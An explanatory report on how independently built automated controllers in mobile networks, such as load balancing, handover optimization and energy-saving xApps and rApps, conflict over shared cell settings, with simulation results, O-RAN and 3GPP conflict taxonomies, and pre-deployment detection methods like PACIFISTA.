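# What telecom automation teaches about conflicts among many independently trained AI controllers

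## What are the automated controllers in a mobile network, and what do they share?

A mobile network connects phones to one another and to the internet through base stations, each of which serves one or more areas called cells. The base stations and their radio links make up the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN's settings need constant adjustment because traffic moves during the day, new buildings block signals and new sites come on air. Operators have planned for more than fifteen years to automate this work, and increasingly they do. The usual design has several automated controllers acting on the same cells, each with its own goal and often from different vendors.

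That makes mobile networks an early case of a problem that now also occurs with AI agents, where several automated systems control the same thing but nobody built them to work together. A controller is any automated function that reads measurements and changes network settings. It may be a neural network or a few hand-written rules, and the difference affects how much of the telecom evidence applies to AI.

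### What there is to adjust

A phone normally holds its connection through one cell, and as its owner moves, the network transfers the connection to a neighbouring cell. This transfer is a handover. The phone keeps measuring the signal of its own cell and of the neighbours, and in 4G it reports a neighbour as a candidate when, in simplified form,

*neighbour's signal + cell individual offset > current cell's signal + margin*

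and when this has stayed true for a set period, the time-to-trigger. The cell individual offset is a number of decibels that the network can set separately for each neighbour. Suppose a phone receives its own cell at −96 and a neighbour at −98 on the usual logarithmic scale, with a margin of 3. With an offset of zero the phone stays, since −98 is less than −93. With an offset of 6 the left side becomes −92 and the phone moves, although the neighbour's signal is weaker. So whoever sets the offset can push phones from one cell to another without touching the radio hardware. A bad value has a price. If the handover comes too late, the connection drops. If it comes too early, the connection may also drop, or the phone may bounce back and forth between two cells.

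Transmit power and antenna tilt change the area a cell covers. More power carries a cell's signal further but also causes more interference in the cells around it. Tilt is the vertical angle of the antenna's beam, which operators can change remotely. Pointing the beam down concentrates the signal near the mast, while raising it extends the signal's reach and increases interference in neighbouring cells. Planners tend to run cells close to full power already, so extending a cell's reach usually means raising its beam.

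Controllers also share the capacity inside a cell. A cell allocates its radio spectrum in physical resource blocks (PRBs), each 180 kilohertz wide in 4G, and ordinarily can't give the same block to two phones at once. An operator can divide one physical network into slices that run as separate networks with their own service guarantees, such as one for emergency services and one for ordinary subscribers. The slices still draw on the same pool of PRBs. *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), includes a use case in which a program keeps redistributing PRBs and other resources among slices on the same base stations.

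These are only the best-known settings. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 per cell.

### The controllers that recur

In 2006 a group of operators founded the NGMN Alliance to tell equipment makers what they needed from the next generation of networks. The alliance's *Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (2007) explains why they wanted automation. Networks had too many parameters to tune by hand, and operators would soon be running 2G, 3G and 4G side by side and did not want to pay more to do so. The document describes optimization as a closed control loop, a repeating cycle of measuring, computing new settings and applying them. It also stresses that every optimization trades coverage, capacity and performance against one another, so a controller for one of them needs the other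 two as constraints.

3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organizations in Asia, Europe and North America, writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. The partners then publish these as their own standards, as 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* explains. For 4G, 3GPP specified a family of controllers called self-organizing network (SON) functions. Its *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* describes the loop each function follows. The function monitors its input data, and when the network misses a target, it runs an optimization algorithm and takes corrective action. It then checks the result and may restore the earlier settings if the network is no better off.

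Five of these functions come up repeatedly in work on conflicts. Load balancing and handover optimization entered the specifications first, and coverage and capacity optimization, energy saving, and cell outage compensation had joined them by 2011. The right-hand columns of the table combine a survey of network automation by Moysen and Giupponi (2017), *From 4G to 5G*, with the worked examples of Wadud and colleagues, though the details vary between products.

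| Controller | What it is for | What it measures | Handover offset | Transmit power | Antenna tilt | Cell on/off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Moving phones from crowded cells to emptier ones | Load of each cell, such as the share of PRBs in use | changes | | | |
| Handover optimization | Fewer dropped connections and needless handovers | Handovers that fail, come too early or too late, or bounce back | changes | changes in some designs | | |
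| Coverage and capacity optimization | Signal everywhere, with room for as much traffic as possible | Signal reports from phones, long-run traffic statistics | | changes | changes | |
| Energy saving | Less electricity when traffic is low | Traffic load | | changes | | changes |
| Cell outage compensation | Filling the gap that a failed cell leaves | Alarms and abnormal statistics | | changes | changes | |

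Four of the five controllers may change transmit power. Load balancing adjusts the handover inequality to move traffic, and handover optimization adjusts the same inequality to keep connections from dropping.

Controllers that change different settings can still affect each other. 3GPP treats the power, tilt and compass direction of a cell's antenna as associated settings, and also associates a cell's settings with those of its neighbours. A controller that tilts an antenna shifts where phones change cells, even though it changes no handover offset. The controllers also use overlapping sets of key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities such as throughput or the share of failed handovers. When one controller's KPI gets worse, the cause may be the weather, a football match or another controller, and the KPI alone is not enough to tell which.

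### From SON functions to xApps and rApps

In the 4G era, SON functions mostly came with the equipment, some running inside the base stations and others on a central management server. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, describe the simplest arrangement, in which one vendor designed, installed and tuned the whole system and resolved any conflicts within it. But operators often had several suppliers, and the NGMN Alliance had already complained that these operators had to write their own software to translate one vendor's performance measurements into another's. A decade later, Moysen and Giupponi found that SON functions inside different vendors' base stations still did not interact easily, so they commonly needed a supervisory layer above them.

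Five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018. The Alliance, which includes operators, vendors and research institutions, writes specifications for a radio access network with open interfaces between its parts. According to UKTIN's *O-RAN Alliance Open Radio Access Network Alliance*, a British guide to the organization, it was founded partly because existing standards had not been enough to make different vendors' systems work together. ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, approves the Alliance's specifications and publishes them under its own name.

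The O-RAN architecture moves many of the controllers out of the equipment and onto two platforms called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). Despite the name, a RIC hosts the programs that do the optimizing rather than doing it itself.

The non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's management system and hosts programs called rApps, whose control loops take a second or more. Some rApps change settings only about once an hour. The near-real-time RIC sits closer to the base stations and hosts xApps, whose loops typically take between 10 milliseconds and one second. An rApp can send policy guidance and additional information to the xApps. The base station itself makes the fastest decisions, such as which phone gets which PRB in the next few milliseconds. Researchers have proposed programs called dApps for that level, which *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes as an emerging extension.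 All these loops run at the same time, and whether they interact depends on the use case, according to ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).

xApps and rApps are plug-in software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned controllers, describes them as versioned packages with a standard installation method, which should let an operator add or replace one without replacing the others.

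The controllers' jobs have changed less than the platforms they run on. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) lists handover optimization, load balancing, coverage and capacity optimization, and energy saving as common xApps in Open RAN. All four were SON functions fifteen years earlier. The newer controllers are faster, at least on paper. Engineers designed the 4G coverage and capacity function to work over days or weeks, whereas an xApp runs on a platform designed for control loops of a second or less. The specifications define what a network can host, but they don't show how many operators run xApps from several vendors side by side.

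### Why operators do not want one large controller

A single program that controlled the whole network would have no other controller to conflict with, but the industry divided the work among many controllers, partly for technical reasons. Automating the whole network was too complex to tackle as one problem, so 3GPP, the NGMN Alliance and several European research projects broke it into use cases. The NGMN operators took theirs from tasks their engineers already did every day, so the division of labour among the controllers partly copies the one among the staff.

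How quickly a controller must act also affects where it should run. A controller on a central server has measurements from the whole network and plenty of computing power, but Moysen and Giupponi point out that it works on long time scales, while one in the base station reacts quickly but has a narrower view of the network. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) gives the example of an operator that wants to adjust scheduling for each slice, in near real time, at the base stations around a landmark. Only xApps on a nearby platform can respond fast enough for that, whereas a program that shuts down half-empty cells overnight can respond more slowly.

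The commercial reason for keeping the programs separate is probably the stronger one. Some developers have combined several goals in one xApp, for example to steer traffic. Wadud and colleagues objected in 2024 that such a program is again a black box from one supplier, and may bring back the dependence on suppliers that Open RAN was supposed to end. Separate programs also let a small company sell one good controller without offering a complete network. Deutsche Telekom's *Open RAN Technical Priority Document* includes RICs that allow "optimization modules customized per operator", which is easier to arrange when the modules are separate.

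This argument is about bargaining power and is no reason to think that separate controllers run a network better than a joint one would. A drawback of using multiple vendors is that the operator, who may have written none of the programs, becomes responsible for conflicts among them, which a single vendor used to handle for its own functions.

### What "independently trained" means

*ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a method for predicting conflicts before deployment, gives the most exact account of the problem. According to the paper, vendors typically design, train and validate their xApps in isolation, so nobody knows how a set of xApps will behave together until they run together. For two controllers, A and B, the formal version of the problem assumes that the operator has recordings of A acting while a simple default rule or a fixed setting stands in for B, and recordings of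 B acting while a default stands in for A, but none of both acting. The operator cannot fill this gap by reading the code, because an xApp that consists of a neural network is opaque. Vendors also rarely test their products against each other's.

Even after installation, xApps and rApps from different vendors share limited information and evolve independently, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026). Two programs that ran without conflict may therefore begin to conflict after one is updated.

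Independently trained controllers are built or trained by their makers without the others present, and the operator cannot see inside them. They can still be related, since two vendors may well use similar methods and simulators, and their products read measurements from the same network.

Many of the controllers in this field are not trained. Moysen and Giupponi reported in 2017 that the SON products on the market relied mainly on heuristics, often as simple as starting an action when a number crosses a threshold. Research has since moved towards learned controllers, but studies of conflict often use substitutes for real ones. In 2024, Wadud and colleagues analysed their method on a mathematical model with five invented xApps, alongside a radio simulation. Two years later, the same researchers explained that most real xApps are not open source and that writing new ones for a large simulation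 takes too long.

Such results carry over to learned controllers when the results depend on what the controllers share, but much less when they depend on how each controller decides. Two programs that set the same transmit power to different values are in conflict whether they are rules or neural networks. But an engineer can read a fixed rule and work out how it will respond to another controller's changes. A learned controller's response may be unlike anything in its training data, and only experiments with learned controllers can show how often this causes trouble.

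## How can two controllers that work alone get in each other's way?

Since the 4G era, researchers have used load balancing and handover optimization as their standard example of two controllers in conflict. Each does its job reasonably well alone, but both work by moving the point at which phones change cells.

### The handover rule

The margin in the handover rule includes the hysteresis, a number of decibels that stops phones from changing cells for a trivial improvement. Without its smaller terms, the rule amounts to

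*target cell's signal − current cell's signal > hysteresis − offset*

The right-hand side is the lead that the target cell must keep for the whole time-to-trigger. The full 4G rule has more terms, and 3GPP lists seven values in it that a handover optimizer may tune.

The phone in cell A from the earlier example receives the neighbouring cell B 2 decibels more weakly than A, and the hysteresis is 3. If A is crowded and B has room, the load balancer raises the offset from 0 to 6. The required lead falls from 3 to −3, and the phone moves to B. But the phone now has a weaker signal and more interference, and the network has had to carry out an extra handover. If enough phones drop their connections or bounce back to A, the handover optimizer may respond by raising A's hysteresis from 3 to 6. The required lead is then 0, so the next phone in the same position stays in the crowded cell. The load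 balancer can then raise the offset again, and the cycle can continue until one of the settings reaches its limit.

Neither controller has changed the other's setting, so a log of each controller's changes would show no overlap. An offset applies to one pair of neighbouring cells, while the hysteresis in this design applies to a whole cell. Raising A's hysteresis cancels the load balancer's work on the border with B and also delays handovers on all of A's other borders, where there may have been no problem.

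Many handover optimizers adjust the offset itself, which makes the clash more obvious. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) calls the offset between adjacent cells the main focus of such controllers, and notes that operators already run rule-based versions on 4G networks. In 3GPP's example, the handover optimizer lowers the offset from cell A to cell B because phones are moving too early, while the load balancer raises it because B is much emptier. 3GPP also counts it as a conflict when both controllers change the offset in the same direction by different amounts. A handover optimizer can also conflict with a person, such as an engineer who lowers an offset through the management system just as the optimizer raises it.

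### Each controller alone

The best-documented experiment on this pair comes from SOCRATES, a self-organizing networks project that the European Union funded from 2008 to 2010. Its researchers first built and tested the two controllers separately.

Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues, in *Load Balancing in Downlink LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*, describe the load balancer. When a cell is overloaded, the program tries larger and larger offsets. For each one it estimates how many phones would move to each neighbour and how much load they would bring, and it accepts the offset only if the neighbour has room. The researchers judged it by the number of unsatisfied users, meaning those who do not get the data rate they need. They first work out a cell's virtual load, which is the number of PRBs that all its users need divided by the number it has. If that exceeds 1, then

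*unsatisfied users = users in the cell × (1 − 1 / virtual load)*

A cell with 20 users and a virtual load of 1.25 has 4 unsatisfied users. In a simulated network with irregular cells and a moving crowd of 40 users, the load balancer cut the average number of unsatisfied users across the network from 9.8 to 4.5.

The handover optimizer is simpler. Jansen, Balan and colleagues, in *Weighted performance based handover parameter optimization in LTE*, arranged pairs of hysteresis and time-to-trigger values in a line from low to high. At fixed intervals the program scores the cell's recent handovers (lower is better) and compares the result with the score under the previous setting. If the score has improved, the program takes another step in the same direction, and if it has got worse, the program reverses direction. In simulation this reduced failed handovers and lost connections but increased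 ping-pongs (handovers after which the phone soon returns to its old cell). For roughly the first 400 seconds, the network lost more connections than it would have with fixed settings, because the program had started in the wrong direction.

The load-balancing and handover controllers each passed a test on their own KPIs. But the load-balancing paper has no data on handover failures, and the handover paper has none on load, so the tests could not show how either controller affected the other's KPIs.

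The handover optimizer also treats any change in the score since its last step as the result of that step. This is a fair approximation unless something else is adjusting the network, such as another program moving the same cell borders.

### Both controllers together

In 2011 much the same group, Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues, ran the two programs on one simulated network in *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*. The network had 36 cells of irregular size and shape, with 14 background users in each. A hotspot of 50 more users crossed the network along a set path. All users moved at 30 kilometres an hour and needed a constant 256 kilobits per second. Each simulation covered 20 minutes. The load balancer acted every second and the handover optimizer every 60 seconds, so the load balancer could change the offsets up to 60 times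 between the optimizer's decisions.

The handover score is the percentage of failed handovers, plus half the percentage of ping-pongs, plus twice the percentage of radio link failures. A radio link failure occurs when a phone loses its connection because the signal is too weak relative to the interference. The last column below shows the score calculated from the published figures.

| Controllers running | Unsatisfied users (average number) | Ping-pong handovers (%) | Failed handovers (%) | Radio link failures (%) | Handover score (lower is better) |
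|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Handover optimization only | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| Load balancing only | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 37.4 |
| Both, uncoordinated | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 (printed as 10) | 9.6 | 22.0 |
| Both, coordinated | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 15.4 |

The paper's table gives 10% failed handovers for the uncoordinated pair, which is almost certainly a misprint. That figure would put the pair's score at 31.0, about 61% above the network with neither controller, but the paper's text gives a rise of about 15%. A figure of 1.0% would give a score of 22.0, a rise of 14%, so the table here uses 1.0%.

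The results are less symmetrical than the decibel example suggests. On average, adding the handover optimizer did not hurt load balancing. The pair left 1.6 users unsatisfied, against 1.8 for load balancing alone, a difference too small to mean much in a paper that gives no error margins. Handover quality worsened, with a score of 22.0 instead of the 12.7 that the handover optimizer reached by itself. The most likely reason is speed, since a program that acts every second can quickly restore a border that another program shifts once a minute.

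Load balancing also did much of the damage on its own. It nearly doubled the handover score, from 19.3 to 37.4, because it sent phones to cells where their signal was weaker. Adding the handover optimizer reversed more than half of that increase. An operator running only the load balancer would have improved both measures by adding the handover optimizer, despite the conflict, but one who already had a working handover optimizer would have seen handovers get worse after adding load balancing. 3GPP allows for this side effect by including the rate of handover failures among the possible targets for a load balancer, with the same target value that the handover optimizer uses, but operators choose which targets to apply.

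The interaction is easier to see in a single cell. Cell 6 lay close to the hotspot's path and took in phones from its overloaded neighbours. With only the handover optimizer running, ping-pongs appeared after about 370 seconds and were gone after two adjustments. With both controllers running, the incoming phones brought radio link failures, which triggered the handover optimizer much earlier. It then kept changing the hysteresis until the end of the simulation, long after the hotspot had moved on. The cell's handovers stayed worse throughout, even though load balancing was active there for only part of that time.

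The paper does not trace the cause step by step, but the handover optimizer's search method is a plausible explanation. If the load balancer moves a border between two of the optimizer's scorings, the optimizer may abandon a good setting or keep a bad one, and then start its next comparison from the wrong place. Such a search can keep swinging because of feedback and timing.

*The SOCRATES SON-Function Coordination Concept* (Bandh, 2011) gives another example in which the wrong change gets blamed. Suppose one controller improves the handover settings while another renumbers nearby cells and accidentally creates confusion between their identifiers. Handover failures rise sharply. Undoing the handover change, which seems the most obvious cause, would remove an improvement and leave the fault in place.

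### What coordination cost

Lobinger and colleagues left both programs as they were and added a coordinator above them, with three rules:

- If a cell's handover statistics get much worse from one observation period to the next, the coordinator reduces that cell's offsets, for example by 2 decibels, or switches load balancing off for a while.
- If load balancing has been active for more than a set share of the handover optimizer's last observation period, for example 10%, the optimizer may not raise the hysteresis in the overloaded cell. It also may not lower the hysteresis in the cells that are taking in phones, since that would send them back.
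- If a KPI jumps well away from its long-term average, the coordinator cancels all offset changes and switches load balancing off for the next few periods.

Only the middle rule restrains the handover optimizer. The researchers justified cancelling the offsets by arguing that load balancing was the more likely cause, since it acts every second and can move an offset by up to 10 decibels. That is a sensible guess about these two programs, but the coordinator does not check whether it is right in each case.

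Coordination lowered the handover score from 22.0 to 15.4. It also doubled the number of unsatisfied users from 1.6 to 3.2, which is still far below the 8.2 with no automation, and produced the most ping-pongs of all five cases. The paper gives a single result for the coordinator, so each rule's separate contribution is unknown.

Lobinger and colleagues conclude that coordination can combine the strengths of both programs and even beat either one alone, and they describe the gains as local in time and area. The averages over the whole 20 minutes do not show coordination beating either program alone. Load balancing alone left fewer users unsatisfied than the coordinated pair did, and handover optimization alone had a better handover score. The coordinated pair is a fairly attractive compromise between the two.

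How attractive the coordinated pair looks depends on the weights in the score, which counts a ping-pong half as heavily as a failed handover and a quarter as heavily as a lost connection. With equal weights, the pair would score 11.7 and the network with no automation 10.6, so the pair would have improved load balancing but made handovers slightly worse. The weights reflect the operator's priorities, so no experiment can supply them.

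The project designed a general framework for coordinating many controllers, but its experiments covered only one specific algorithm for two of them, and most of the framework had not been implemented. Bandh, who reviewed the project, thought the coordination results were good for this special case but did not generalize.

### The same pair as xApps

Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, later simulated the same pair of controllers in O-RAN. A load-balancing xApp changed the offset, and a handover xApp changed the hysteresis and the time-to-trigger, the same division of settings as in SOCRATES. With no coordination, about 310 users made 5,630 handovers in 200 seconds, of which 3,371 were ping-pongs. Each user averaged about 18 handovers, or one every 11 seconds, so the setup was much harsher than ordinary use.

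Giving the handover xApp priority cut ping-pongs by about 3% and left the number of radio link failures unchanged at 204. About 60% of handovers were ping-pongs with or without an arbiter, which suggests that most ping-pongs had some cause other than conflict between the xApps. The experiment did not include a run with only one xApp, so it cannot show how much harm came from combining them.

Priority also had an uncertain effect on load. In this experiment, blocked calls fell only from 547 to 542. In a companion paper, *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), giving the handover xApp priority cut total handovers by over 7%, but more calls failed to get through because the load balancer could no longer relieve crowded cells.

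More recent work still ranks this pair as the worst of the common ones. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four xApps, for handovers, load balancing, coverage and energy saving, and rated how severely each of the six possible pairs conflicted on a scale from 0 to 1. Handover optimization and load balancing conflicted most, at 0.241, and load balancing and energy saving least, at 0.018. The handover controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so the conflict is not limited to the simple step-by-step search of 2011. The ranking comes from one simulated network with fixed traffic, and a different layout could change it.

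### Three controllers and one antenna

3GPP describes a worse conflict, in which outage compensation, coverage optimization and energy saving all act on the same cell. This is a worked example with four neighbouring cells and is not backed by measurements.

Cell 1 fails, and outage compensation changes the power, tilt and compass direction of the antennas at cells 2 and 3 to cover the gap. While it is making these changes, the coverage optimizer detects failing connections and falling throughput in and around cell 1 and identifies a coverage problem, which outage compensation is already treating. At the same time, cell 4 is about to shut down to save electricity, and the energy-saving controller is adjusting cell 2 to cover cell 4's area as well.

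Cell 2 may now receive three different sets of values for the same antenna. Unlike the hysteresis and the offset, these values are for the same settings, so at most one set can take effect. Two of the controllers also rely on cell 2 to cover different areas. Cell 4 may have to stay on if the antenna serves cell 1's area, and cell 1's users may have no signal if it serves cell 4's. The right choice depends on whether cell 2 can cover both areas at once, and none of the three controllers needs that information to do its own job. 3GPP gives the decision to a coordination function.

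The conflict can continue after cell 1 is working again. Outage compensation then stops, but the coverage optimizer may tilt cell 2's antenna down for a cleaner signal while the energy-saving controller tilts it up to keep covering cell 4. This part of the scenario is still relevant today. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* tests its method on a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp, and describes their conflict as common.

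3GPP says that in the three-way case "prevention is hardly possible", since nobody can schedule an outage. It says nearly the same about load balancing and handover optimization, because the only sure way to prevent conflict is to switch one of them off, and the operator needs both. Switching a controller off can also cause problems. Operators sometimes disable the function that keeps each cell's list of neighbours up to date, because a stable network hardly needs it. If a cell then fails and outage compensation extends the coverage of the cells around it, some of them border on cells that are missing from their lists, and handovers get worse.

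## What kinds of conflict are there, and how are they found?

When a load balancer and a handover optimizer both change the same handover offset, the O-RAN Alliance calls it a direct conflict. When one changes the offset and the other changes the hysteresis, the conflict is indirect, though phones at the cell border may get equally poor service. An operator can find a direct conflict by comparing the two controllers' lists of settings, but finding an indirect one requires knowing how the settings affect the network.

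### O-RAN's three types

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *PACIFISTA*, restate the Alliance's three definitions. The examples here come from Wadud and colleagues.

- In a direct conflict, two controllers control the same setting. Handover optimization and coverage optimization may both set a cell's transmit power, and ask for different values.
- In an indirect conflict, the controllers control different settings, but these affect each other or the same KPI, and the dependency is observable. A coverage optimizer changes an antenna's tilt, and more calls drop in an area where the handover optimizer is trying to prevent dropped calls.
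- An implicit conflict is the same, except that the dependency is not observable. A load balancer moves phones into neighbouring cells while an energy-saving controller lowers the power of those cells, so the phones get a weak signal and more handovers fail.

Wadud and colleagues complain that the Alliance's definitions are unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflict. One reason is that the difference depends on what the operator knows. An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once somebody discovers the dependency, even though nothing in the network has changed. The energy-saving example is therefore a doubtful case of implicit conflict, since any radio engineer knows that reducing power weakens the signal.

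Other researchers define implicit conflicts differently. Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues (2025), in *COMIX*, describe them as decisions that each suit their own controller's goal but together leave the network in a bad state, which usually becomes apparent only over long operation. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use the term when one controller's settings affect another's. Counts of implicit conflicts are therefore hard to compare across papers.

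The PACIFISTA paper regroups indirect and implicit conflicts into parameter conflicts and KPI conflicts. In a parameter conflict, one setting affects another, as when an rApp switches off a base station while an xApp is adjusting its transmit power. In a KPI conflict, different settings affect the same KPI. These categories are more useful for building a detector because they describe the network and don't change when the operator learns more about it.

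### One platform or several

Conflicts also differ in where the controllers run. Giannopoulos and colleagues call a conflict vertical when it crosses layers, such as when an xApp acts against an rApp's policy, and horizontal when it occurs between xApps. The xApps in a horizontal conflict can run on the same near-real-time RIC or on separate ones that control neighbouring base stations.

The scheme applies the direct, indirect and implicit labels only to xApps on the same RIC. But the same dependencies can cross layers, as when an rApp switches off a base station that an xApp is controlling. A detector that receives only the requests on its own RIC would miss both the rApp's command and the actions of xApps on a neighbouring RIC.

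### 3GPP's list

3GPP has a newer list, which covers closed control loops in general. The published version is in ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), and it has five main types:

- Outcome conflicts occur when loops want incompatible results. Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Revise terminology on CCL conflicts* (2024), a proposal from the drafting stage, gives the example of one loop that wants load above 90% to make full use of the equipment and another that wants it below 90% to avoid congestion.
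- Scope conflicts occur when one loop controls something that another measures. An energy-saving loop may switch off a cell whose load a load balancer is using in its calculations.
- Trigger-time conflicts come from starting loops in the wrong order. If energy saving runs just after handover optimization, it changes the conditions that the handover optimizer has just measured.
- Action conflicts are contradictory changes to the same setting.
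- Metric-value conflicts occur when loops change different settings, but one loop's changes affect the other's KPI. A loop that tilts an antenna to reduce interference may disturb handovers.

3GPP further divides action and metric-value conflicts by timing. Two contradictory actions are concurrent if the second comes before the first has taken effect. ETSI puts this delay at a few seconds for load balancing and several minutes for some handover decisions. When the actions are further apart, each loop has time to detect that its own change worked before the other loop reverses it, and the setting can flip back and forth indefinitely. The specification describes this as the more likely form of action conflict.

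The table matches the lists as closely as their definitions allow.

| What happens | O-RAN type | PACIFISTA type | 3GPP type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers change the same setting | Direct | Direct | Action |
| One controller's setting limits or overrides another's | Indirect or implicit | Parameter | No exact match |
| Different settings affect the same KPI | Indirect or implicit | KPI | Metric-value |
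| One controller changes what another measures | No separate type | No separate type | Scope |
| Controllers run in an unsuitable order | No separate type | No separate type | Trigger-time |
| Controllers have incompatible targets | No separate type | No separate type | Outcome |

3GPP does not define a conflict type by whether anyone knows of the underlying dependency. Its closest concept is an unbounded impact scope. For example, a control loop's action in cell A may be expected to affect only cells A to D, but also affect E and F.

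The list of conflict types changed during drafting. Nokia's version had goal-target, direct-action, indirect-target, execution-time and scope conflicts, which are closer to O-RAN's vocabulary. Huawei's *Rel-19 pCR TS 28.567 Remove the descriptions related to target and goal* later proposed dropping the words "target" and "goal", citing a consensus from earlier meetings. The published specification mostly refers to desired outcomes instead, but it lists outcome conflicts as a separate type in one passage and treats them as part of scope conflicts in another.

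ETSI also distinguishes potential conflicts from actual ones. Overlapping scopes, for example, count as an actual conflict only if they lead to bad results. For metric-value conflicts, the operator may set the threshold at which a worse KPI confirms the conflict. A useful detector therefore has to find overlaps and estimate how much harm they do.

### Before deployment: profiling each controller

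PACIFISTA does both before a controller reaches the live network. It needs no access to the controller's code, and works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a list of the settings that the controller changes.
2. The operator runs the controller in a sandbox, which may be an emulator, a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) or an isolated part of the real network. It repeats the test for each operating condition of interest, such as a particular layout of base stations with a certain number of phones, pattern of movement and amount of traffic. Settings that the controller does not change may stay fixed or follow some other policy.
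3. PACIFISTA turns the recordings into a statistical profile. For each setting and KPI, the profile has a function *F(x)*, the share of samples in which the value was *x* or lower. If a controller gave a slice 10 PRBs or fewer in 70% of the samples, then *F(10)* = 0.7.
4. PACIFISTA links the controllers, settings and KPIs in a layered graph to find possible conflicts.
5. It compares the profiles of each pair of controllers and combines the differences into a severity index between 0 and 1.

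The graph has the controllers in its top layer, with a line from each controller to every setting it changes and from each setting to every KPI it affects. Two controllers have a direct conflict if they change the same setting, and a KPI conflict if they affect the same KPI through different settings. A second graph links settings to other settings to reveal parameter conflicts. The developers' lists supply the lines from controllers to settings, but the lines from settings to KPIs have to be worked out, and Brach del Prever and colleagues suggest doing this through causal analysis of recorded data.

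For the severity index, PACIFISTA measures the distance between two profiles in two ways. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

*D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|*

The other measure uses the area between the curves, where *L* is the range of values:

*D = √( (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )*

The largest gap is good at showing that two controllers behave differently, but it soon reaches its maximum. In one comparison, it was 0.98 between the first and third test programs and 1.00 between the first and fifth. The area measure was 0.49 and 0.81 for the same pairs, which separates a moderate disagreement over PRBs from a large one. The severity index is usually an average of the distances for the KPIs the operator cares about, and the operator can give some KPIs more weight. The operator can then set a maximum severity and prevent controllers from running together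 if their index exceeds it.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested the method on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator that uses real radio hardware, with one base station and six phones in three slices. Five of the test programs drew a random PRB allocation every 250 milliseconds, each around its own average. The conflict between two programs with similar averages had a severity of 0.21 for the broadband slice, and running them together cut that slice's throughput by 16% compared with running the first program alone. A pair with a severity of 0.59 cut it by 32%.

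The same programs did almost no harm to a slice for low-latency traffic. The second pair disagreed strongly over that slice's PRBs, with a distance of 0.65, but the conflict's severity was only about 0.01 because the slice had so little traffic that even the smallest allocation could empty its queue. Counting direct conflicts would have overstated the problem.

The severity index has a more basic weakness, because it profiles each controller separately and then compares the profiles. Suppose two controllers each give a slice 10 PRBs half of the time and 30 the other half, but at opposite times. Their profiles are identical, so the distance between them is zero, although they disagree at every moment. A combination of settings may also harm a KPI even though each setting is harmless alone. The graph would flag that KPI if it had the right lines, but the severity index could still be close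 to zero.

The joint tests were also easy in that they used the random programs, which do not respond to what another controller does. The paper includes three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but it compares their separate profiles and reports no joint runs.

### Predicting the effect on performance

A severity of 0.59 does not tell an operator how much throughput it will lose. The 2026 follow-up uses the same profiles to predict the values of settings and KPIs when two controllers run together. It starts from the fact that, in a direct conflict, the latest command stays in force until the next one arrives. A controller that sends commands more often should therefore have more influence. If controller *i* acts every *τᵢ* seconds, its weight is

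*wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/τⱼ)*

and the predicted profile is the weighted average of the separate profiles. With an energy-saving controller acting every 2 seconds and a throughput controller every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

The formula's weights can be wrong when the controllers run on synchronized timers. If both act once a second and one always acts just after the other, the later command is in force nearly all the time, but the formula gives each a weight of one half. Brach del Prever and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to the time each command stays in force.

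They tested the prediction on Colosseum with three users and one base station. The energy-saving controller removed PRBs from the slices and the throughput controller added them, both in steps of three. The table shows the largest gap between the predicted and measured curves for the broadband slice. For comparison, the last row shows the gap between the two controllers when each ran alone.

| Energy saving acts every | Throughput controller acts every | PRBs | Throughput | Data waiting in the buffer |
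|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Gap between the controllers alone | | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The throughput predictions are fairly good. The buffer predictions look worse, because every error is larger than the gap between the two controllers. A weighted average always lies between the two separate curves, so when the controllers ran together, the measured curve must have fallen outside them somewhere, at buffer levels that no mixture of the separate profiles would have predicted. The method did better on the area measure, with no error above 0.12 for any of the three quantities.

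The large PRB error in the second row probably arose because the network rarely reached the low allocations in the energy-saving controller's separate profile. According to the paper, this happened because the controller always leaves enough capacity for current requests and moves in small steps. Its behaviour therefore depended on the situation the other controller had created.

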